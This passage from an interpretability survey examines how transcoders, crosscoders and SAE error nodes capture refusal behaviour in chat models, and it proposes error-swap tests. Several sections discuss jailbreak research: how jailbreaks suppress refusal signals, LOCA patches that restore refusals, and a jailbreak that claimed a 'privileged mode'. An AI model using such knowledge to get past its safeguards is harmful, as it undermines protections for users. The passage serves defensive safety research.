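They replaced every MLP in the fine-tuned model with the base model's MLP and an adapter, kept the fine-tuned model's attention layers, and trained only the adapters. The training loss has four terms. The first is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and rebuilt models, and the second is the difference between their residual streams at each layer. The third, a "bridging" term, compares the predictions again after feeding the output of one model's early layers into the other's later layers. This makes later adapters less likely to compensate for errors in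 earlier ones. The fourth penalises active features to keep them sparse.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning transcripts. They used 8,192 features in each of 28 layers and about 380 million tokens of reasoning text. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Different next token |
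|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus adapters with 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| The same, plus adapters with 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Reasoning model with retrained MLPs and no sparsity limit | 8.5% |

Perfect base-model transcoders, put in place of the reasoning model's MLPs, would behave exactly like this hybrid and so get the most likely token wrong 28.5 per cent of the time. In an attribution graph, error nodes would contain all of that discrepancy. Chat training might change the MLPs less than this reasoning training did, but the result shows that the mismatch can be large even without ordinary transcoder error.

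The adapters removed most of the discrepancy with very few features, whereas Hu and colleagues report that a dictionary for a whole activation or MLP typically needs 20 to 200 active features per token. The rebuilt models also wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's, and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of its improvement on tests of mathematics and science. This suggests that a change in an MLP can be much easier to describe than the whole MLP.

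Hu and colleagues then used an attribution graph to study backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider. After about 1,100 tokens on a competition problem, a model with adapters had found the correct answer, 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions to this word came from adapter features that promote hesitation words. Those features received some input from features active on the chat template, and the rest came directly from the text's token embeddings. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the answer "70", and no features for checking the work or for doubt, so the model seems to have predicted "Wait" without detecting a problem.

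They tested this by using fixed criteria to select 5,623 hesitation and template features, about 2.4 per cent of the total. Removing these features lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, which is not very surprising because they had chosen most of the features for promoting such words. Adding the features to the hybrid model, which almost never produced "wait", is a better test, and it raised the frequency to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens.

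The backtracking graph has no error nodes because Hu and colleagues traced a base model fitted with adapters, which only approximates the reasoning model. They note that tracing the reasoning model itself would require error nodes. Their graphs also don't explain the base model's computation, because an edge between two adapter features can pass through any number of the base model's MLPs without showing the concepts in them.

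This would limit what such a graph could show about refusal. If chat training mainly connects an older concept of danger to refusal, an adapter might have a clear refusal feature with an edge directly from the word "bomb". A researcher would see which words mattered and what chat training had added, but not the concept in between. An adapter would be useful for studying Haiku's refusal of the spelled-out request if Chen and Lindsey are right that Haiku learned to recognise such requests during later training, and if it did so in its MLPs.

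Hu and colleagues suggest applying adapters to the training that turns a model into an assistant, but they have not tested this. The first step would be to put the base model's MLPs into a chat model and check whether this hybrid still refuses. If it does, the change that matters for refusal may be in the attention layers, which an adapter doesn't model. The same check for reasoning supported the use of adapters, because the hybrid showed little sign of reasoning. Hu and colleagues also cite Jain and colleagues (2024), who found that safety fine-tuning makes small changes to MLP weights that separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, which is a reason to expect adapters to capture some of the change.

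The adapters would then need training text with harmful requests, refusals and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They would also have to restore the right decisions on kinds of jailbreak absent from that text, to show that they had learned more than the style of refusals. Choosing the models is harder, because an adapter learns everything that differs between them. When a language model sorted 7,000 of the reasoning adapter's features, it classified only 8.6 per cent as being about reasoning, and most of the others as being about general language or technical subjects. An adapter for an ordinary chat model would likewise use many features for tone, formatting and knowledge. A pair of models that differed only in safety training would be much better, but developers rarely publish one.

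### Refusal features in crosscoders

A crosscoder for a base and a chat model compares their activations instead of their MLPs. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of both versions of Gemma 2 2B, with a mixture of web text and chats. Each feature j has a single activation f_j on a token but a separate decoder vector for each model:

base activation ≈ sum of f_j × d_j(base) + constant

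chat activation ≈ sum of f_j × d_j(chat) + constant

A feature seems specific to the chat model if its base vector shrinks to zero. Minder and colleagues show that this is often an artefact of the usual sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the length of the base and chat vectors, so training can eliminate the base vector even if the concept is weakly present in the base model. The base model may also represent the same concept through a combination of other features. With the usual penalty, 3,176 features looked specific to the chat model, but most failed a test for these two problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features in each batch, largely avoided the artefacts.

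The BatchTopK crosscoder had several refusal features with different triggers. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another was active on a hostile remark about a nationality, but not on a question about making a bomb. Including chats in the training text can therefore produce fairly specific refusal features, although the experiment had no crosscoder trained only on web text for comparison. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations, so it can't show whether chat training creates refusal features or, as Galichin and colleagues argue, mostly changes when existing features are active.

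Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour was in the crosscoder's error. They took the base model's activation at the crosscoder's layer, replaced part of it with the corresponding part from the chat model, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Replacing the reconstructed part closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole answers and 78 per cent over the first few words. Replacing only the error did slightly better than this over whole answers, but more than twice as badly over the first few words.

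Even with chats in its training text, this dictionary left at least as much of the difference in behaviour in its error as it captured. The result for the first few words is more encouraging for research on refusals, since a model usually commits to refusing at the start of its answer. However, most of the conversations were ordinary, and the researchers left out the first token, where a refusal often begins. It would be risky to assume from this result that the dictionary captures most of a refusal.

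About 40 per cent of the features specific to the chat model were mainly active on template tokens. Minder and colleagues found that using the chat model's activations on only those tokens brought predictions about as close to the chat model's as using the better half of the chat-specific features. Li and colleagues, who designed their training method for chat models, found that changing special tokens' activations through an SAE could improve a model's answers. Neither result concerns refusals, but much refusal research measures activations on these tokens. A dictionary that reconstructs them poorly could miss a large part of the decision whether to refuse, even if its average error over a conversation is low.

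### Adding a dictionary for the error

Researchers can also leave an existing dictionary unchanged and train a second one on its error. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, did this for SAEs. The second dictionary receives the same activation x as the original, but it learns to predict what the original missed:

e = x − SAE(x)

SAE₂(x) = W′_dec f(W′_enc x + b′_enc) ≈ e

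The sum of the two outputs is the new reconstruction of x. The second SAE has no constant in its output, so it adds nothing when none of its features are active. Koriagin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of three kinds of text, using a billion tokens each time. Each had 1,024 features, of which about five were active on an average token in its kind of text. The table gives the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained on each kind of text.

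| Text | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 33.2% | 24.4% |

Unexplained variance fell by between a sixth and a half, while performance on general web text changed by less than 1 per cent. Some of the gain may come just from having more features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a series of SAEs on one another's errors, using the same kind of text throughout, and argues that this can also improve reconstruction. A second SAE trained on more web text would be a useful control for the chemistry and UN results.

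The same method should work for transcoders, although these experiments used only SAEs. The second dictionary would learn to predict MLP(x) − TC(x), which is the vector in an error node. Its features would have encoders, so a graph could trace their inputs back to earlier nodes. Only what both dictionaries missed would remain as error. If the error feeding a harmful-request feature came from a few concepts missing from the transcoder, those concepts might appear as features in the second dictionary. The second dictionary would probably explain much less of the error if it came from many small inaccuracies.

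Koriagin and colleagues also trained the whole original SAE further on the new text. For Qwen on UN debates, this reduced the unexplained variance to 15.0 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent with a second SAE. But the variance explained on general web text fell from 71.9 to 51.5 per cent, and to 44.8 per cent after training on chemistry. Conversations cover many more subjects than chemistry does, so the loss from training on chats may be smaller. The loss could still matter for refusals, because a dictionary needs to represent particular harms as well as requests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for particular harms were active mostly in the kind of text used for pretraining.

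A second dictionary can also damage performance on general text if it is trained on too few tokens. With fewer than 100 million, it reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31 per cent, and the interference became negligible only after about 200 million. At 400 tokens per conversation, 200 million tokens would require half a million conversations, and the full billion would require 2.5 million. LMSYS-Chat-1M has only a million conversations, most of them harmless. Researchers who wanted to train a second dictionary on harmful requests alone would probably have to generate many of the requests or repeat the ones they had.

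Training on text like that could easily produce features that are too specific. The chemistry dictionary learned features for hydrogen chemistry and for energy values in chemical text, which a chemist would want. But a dictionary trained on known jailbreaks could similarly learn a feature for each known way of disguising a harmful request, and be of little use on new ones. This may have happened in Smith and colleagues' experiment.

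## How to test what an error node carries

A better dictionary could reduce the error in a graph of a refusal without explaining the refusal, because the error it removes may be mostly unrelated to refusing. Saying that "the refusal is hidden in the error nodes" combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the error is large, meaning that much of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The replacement and completeness scores measure this, and one graph is enough to show it for one prompt. A stronger claim is that the error affects the refusal, so that changing the error would make the model less likely to refuse. To show this, researchers have to change the error and see how the model's answer changes. The strongest claim is that the error contains computation specific to refusal, meaning computation that distinguishes requests the model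 refuses from very similar ones it answers. Showing this requires the same intervention, plus controls for the prompt's subject, length and style.

An error could affect a refusal without being specific to it. For example, if the error helped the model recognise English text, removing it might stop the refusal but would also spoil the answer to a question about cakes. When Wagle and colleagues removed all the error from Llama 2, the predictions changed so much that the result is not evidence about refusal in particular.

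### Reconstruction error on ordinary text

The main studies of what reconstruction error contains date from 2024 and concern SAEs on ordinary text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear map B could predict an SAE's error from the activation x:

e = Bx + remainder

The experiments used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations on text from the Pile. The linear part, Bx, accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear map also explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

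The linear part probably includes features that the SAE has not learned. It shrank as the SAEs became wider, whereas in the middle layers the remainder stayed about the same size at a given sparsity. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error of one Gemma SAE. The one trained on the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the remainder, and its features were slightly easier to interpret. These small differences suggest that adding features will not remove all of the error. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder isn't harmless noise.

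A transcoder's error would need a different interpretation because the transcoder's target is the MLP's output. A map from the input x to the error would also pick up any nearly linear computation that the transcoder had failed to copy.

The length of an error vector does not reliably predict its effect. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, and he called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a purely random direction does not reflect this. When they used the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, the effect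 was generally much closer to that of the SAE's error, though this varied by layer, and the errors no longer looked pathological. For research on refusals, a random vector of the same length is therefore too weak a control, since almost any realistic vector would have a larger effect.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested how much SAE errors contribute to choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They built circuits for this task from SAE features and errors in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They then set everything outside each circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's ability remained. Leaving out the residual-stream SAE errors severely damaged performance, while leaving out the MLP and attention SAE errors did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with another method of selecting nodes.

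The result for MLP errors is probably the better guide to transcoders. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything that earlier layers have written, so removing its error removes part of what all those layers computed. A transcoder's error covers only one MLP's output, although predicting that output from the MLP's input is harder than reconstructing it from itself.

Marks and colleagues also removed a few nodes from the circuits while leaving every error in place, and the model could no longer choose the right verb. The errors therefore mattered, but they were not enough for the task without the features. The same may be true of refusal, and if so, it would be misleading to attribute it to the features or the errors alone.

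### Comparing error shares

Whether error is unusually large on harmful prompts is the easiest question to test. For each prompt, the error share is

error share = 1 − replacement score

To separate harmful content from the way a jailbreak disguises it, researchers could write each request in four versions of similar length, where the letters stand for the average error share:

| | Plain | Disguised |
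|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | B |
| Harmless | C | D |

A − C gives the effect of harmful content in plain requests, and D − C gives the effect of the disguise on harmless ones. If error is especially high when a disguise hides harmful content, (B − D) − (A − C) will be positive. The spelled-out questions about making and detecting a bomb, which Haiku refused, would belong in the right-hand column.

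The share also depends on where the graph starts. Tracing back from a harmful-request feature would be more relevant than tracing back from the first word of the answer. To study planning in the Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen measured over whole datasets how much of the influence on "a" or "an" passed through features for the noun the model was about to write, then compared correct and incorrect answers. One could make a similar comparison for refusals and error nodes with the same public transcoders.

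### Projecting the error on the refusal direction

A high error share doesn't show what the error represents. A more specific measure is how much of an MLP's contribution to the refusal direction r is in its transcoder's error. With Δ again standing for the mean on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones, the share at layer k is

(r · Δe(k)) / (r · ΔMLP(k))

A value of 0.4 means that the error contains 40 per cent of what this MLP adds along r. The value can be negative or greater than 1 if the contributions of the features and the error have opposite signs along r, and it becomes unstable if the MLP adds almost nothing along r. Summing the contributions over layers before dividing would reduce this instability.

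For an SAE, the equivalent share comes from comparing r with its reconstruction r̂:

(r · Δe) / ‖r‖² = 1 − (r · r̂) / ‖r‖²

Kissane et al., Yeo et al. and Joad et al. (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*) made similar comparisons, but only with SAEs.

An error can also contribute to a refusal without pointing along r, by activating an earlier feature that leads to the refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026) used causal tracing to find a pattern of earlier activations that often persists when an attack suppresses the final refusal signal. Researchers should therefore also project the error onto the encoder vector of a harmful-request feature, w_enc · e. An attribution graph already contains this number as an edge weight, but it is more informative when compared with the value on a matched harmless prompt.

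Even a large projection or a successful classifier, like the one Anthropic trained on an SAE's error, shows only that the error contains relevant information. The model may never use that information, and Hanna and Ameisen make the same point about similar methods in research on planning.

### Swapping errors between prompts

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers could give one prompt the errors of another. Marks and colleagues give the general formula for the effect of changing a node a:

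effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Here x is the prompt, a′ is the node's value on a different prompt, and m is any number calculated from the output. For refusals, m could be the logit of the first word of a refusal, written L below. Researchers would run the harmless prompt with transcoders in place, but add the harmful prompt's errors instead of its own:

layer output = TC(x) + e_harmful

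With its own errors, the harmless prompt would give exactly the original model's output, so any change in L comes from the swap. The result is easiest to read as a fraction of the whole difference between the prompts:

swap effect = [L(harmless prompt, harmful errors) − L(harmless prompt)] / [L(harmful prompt) − L(harmless prompt)]

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect on the logit, and a value of 1 means the errors alone raised it to its level on the harmful prompt. The reverse swap would show whether the logit stays high on the harmful prompt without that prompt's own errors. Researchers could also run each swap with attention frozen and then unfrozen, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

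It is tempting to estimate the effect from gradients, which is much cheaper than running every swap. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares the two calculations for a change δ in an activation a:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

The estimate treats the model as linear around a. Most of its inaccuracy comes from the quadratic term it leaves out, which usually matters more for larger changes. Swapping every error node at once is a large change, so researchers should run the model with the swapped errors instead of relying on the estimate.

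The swap is limited because it holds the errors fixed while the features respond. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found in tests on Pythia-70M that changing a feature also changes what the SAE fails to reconstruct, and that holding the error at its old value leaves this change out. A swap therefore measures the effect of a particular set of errors, but not everything that would follow if the model had computed them itself.

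A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), recommends random directions of matched length as one control. It also warns that a component may look unnecessary because another does the same job, so if the swap has no effect, the errors may still carry refusal information that the features also supply. *PatchBench* (2026) suggests another control. It starts from 400 successful jailbreaks and tests whether a repair also stops similar attacks without changing the answers to similar harmless prompts. It would also be important to know whether an error swap raises the refusal logit only where expected.

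### A worked example

Suppose the error share is 40 per cent for harmful prompts and 38 per cent for harmless prompts of the same length and format. All numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, assume that every contribution reaches the refusal logit directly, so the logit is the sum of the contributions from features and error.

| Prompts | From features | From error | Refusal logit | Error share |
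|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 40% |
| Harmless | 1.24 | −0.76 | 0.48 | 38% |

Giving the harmless prompts the harmful prompts' errors raises the refusal logit by 4.76, to 1.24 + 4.00 = 5.24. This is half of the 9.52 difference in the logit between the two kinds of prompt. The error shares are nearly equal because they ignore signs, but the error raises the refusal logit on harmful prompts and slightly lowers it on harmless ones.

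These results support the claims that the error is large and that it affects the refusal, but not that it is unusually large on harmful prompts. They also don't yet show that the error holds computation specific to refusal. If, for example, the harmful prompts mention bombs and the harmless ones mention cakes, the swap could have worked by carrying over the topic.

To check this, researchers could swap in the errors from harmless prompts about bombs, such as questions about how police detect them. If these errors raised the refusal logit to 4.90, they would produce 46 per cent of the difference, almost as much as the harmful prompts' errors, and the error would seem to carry mainly information about the subject. If they raised it only to 0.60, about 1 per cent of the difference, the error would seem to carry something about the harmful request itself. The claim about refusal would be even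 stronger if the swap had little effect on unrelated parts of the answer, such as its language.

### Retraining with only the data changed

None of these tests shows why the transcoder missed something. To find out whether training on web text is the cause, researchers would have to train some transcoders on web text and others on conversations, keeping the model, chat template, number of features, sparsity and number of tokens the same. They would also need several training runs of each kind to account for chance differences. The public transcoders adapted to chats cannot settle this, because their developers changed the model and the training text at the same time.

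Error would probably fall on all conversations, so the question is whether it falls further on harmful requests:

extra benefit = (web error share − chat error share on harmful requests) − (web error share − chat error share on harmless requests)

A positive value would mean that training on conversations helps the transcoder with harmful requests in particular. Repeating the swap with each transcoder would also be worthwhile, because training on conversations might lower the error share by teaching a transcoder about greetings and lists, without changing the part of the error that affects refusal.

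### Restoring refusals in jailbroken prompts

The closest published work to the swap test changes activations rather than errors. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) look for the smallest change that makes a model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt. Each case pairs a plain harmful request that the model refused with a jailbreak version that it answered. The pairs come from 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. The models were chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

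The two prompts usually differ in length, so the method, called LOCA, stretches or shortens the plain request until each of its tokens has a partner in the jailbreak. It then considers every token and every decoder vector v in an SAE for one layer. It uses gradients to estimate which single change would bring the prediction for the first word closest to the model's prediction on the plain request. LOCA makes that change, recalculates the gradients and repeats the process up to 20 times. Each change, or patch, replaces the part of the jailbreak's activation h_j that lies along v with the corresponding part from the plain request, h_o:

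new h_j = h_j − v(v · h_j) + v(v · h_o)

In Llama's early layers, LOCA restored refusal after an average of 6 to 8 patches. It took an average of about 9 patches in Gemma 3, 10 in Qwen3 and 12 in Gemma 2, but only from later layers. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted from Yeo and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues, often failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. Most of the improvement came from choosing a specific token for each patch and recalculating after every step.

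These results count an answer as a refusal if its first word matches that of the original refusal. This measure fails when the jailbreak answer also begins with that word, as it did in about 10 per cent of the eligible Llama pairs. On a sample of 50 Llama prompts, LOCA also stopped more jailbreaks than the other methods when a separate classifier scored the whole answer.

It would be easy to conclude that six SAE features explain why a jailbreak worked, but the SAE supplied only the directions. LOCA doesn't use its feature activations. The amount that a patch changes along v includes both the reconstruction and the error:

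v · (h_o − h_j) = v · [SAE(h_o) − SAE(h_j)] + v · (e_o − e_j)

A patch could therefore restore a refusal partly or entirely by transferring error. Patching the two terms separately would make the experiment a swap test for SAEs.

The number of patches is also hard to interpret without a control that uses random directions with realistic covariance. LOCA chooses from thousands of directions at every token, so some small combination might work even if the individual features meant little. Matching the tokens of the two prompts at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja find this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens of the plain request share similar information about safety. If so, a patch may restore a general signal of harm without correcting whatever the jailbreak did at that token.

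The case study shows how much the interpretation depends on the layer. The jailbreak told Llama that it was operating in a privileged mode. In a middle layer, two patches were enough, one strengthening a feature that is active after harmful requests and the other weakening a feature for requests to write code. This explanation makes sense because the jailbreak might have made the request look like a technical task.

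In an early layer, making Llama refuse took five patches, and the patched features were much harder to understand. One was active on generic text, another on text about newsletters and website cookies, and a third on full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The last patch made Llama refuse even though it strengthened a feature for generally harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. They say interpreting Llama's early layers is slow and error-prone, largely because of the SAEs. Their gradient estimates were also less accurate in the earliest layer they tested.

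They found Llama much easier to interpret than Gemma 2 and attribute this to the chats in the training text of Llama's SAEs. This fits the web-text explanation, but it is an informal impression, and the two models and their SAEs differ in other ways. The confusing early-layer features came from Llama's SAEs, so training partly on chats evidently didn't make every layer readable.

### Tests on refusals so far

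Other research on refusal also does not separate the features from the error. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) replaces the outputs of whole MLP and attention layers to find which ones matter when researchers steer a model towards or away from refusal. The table shows where published tests of refusal exist.

| Test | With SAEs | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Error shares on matched harmful and harmless prompts | None found | None found |
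| Comparison of the refusal direction with its reconstruction | Kissane and colleagues; Yeo and colleagues; Joad and colleagues | None found |
| Swapping only the errors between prompts | None found | None found |
| Retraining with only the text changed | Kissane and colleagues | None found |

The swap test would not require training anything, because public transcoders exist for the chat versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Writing the prompts would be harder, because each harmful prompt would need a harmless partner with the same number of tokens and the important words in the same positions. Stretching one prompt to fit another, as LOCA does, would attach errors to tokens they didn't come from.
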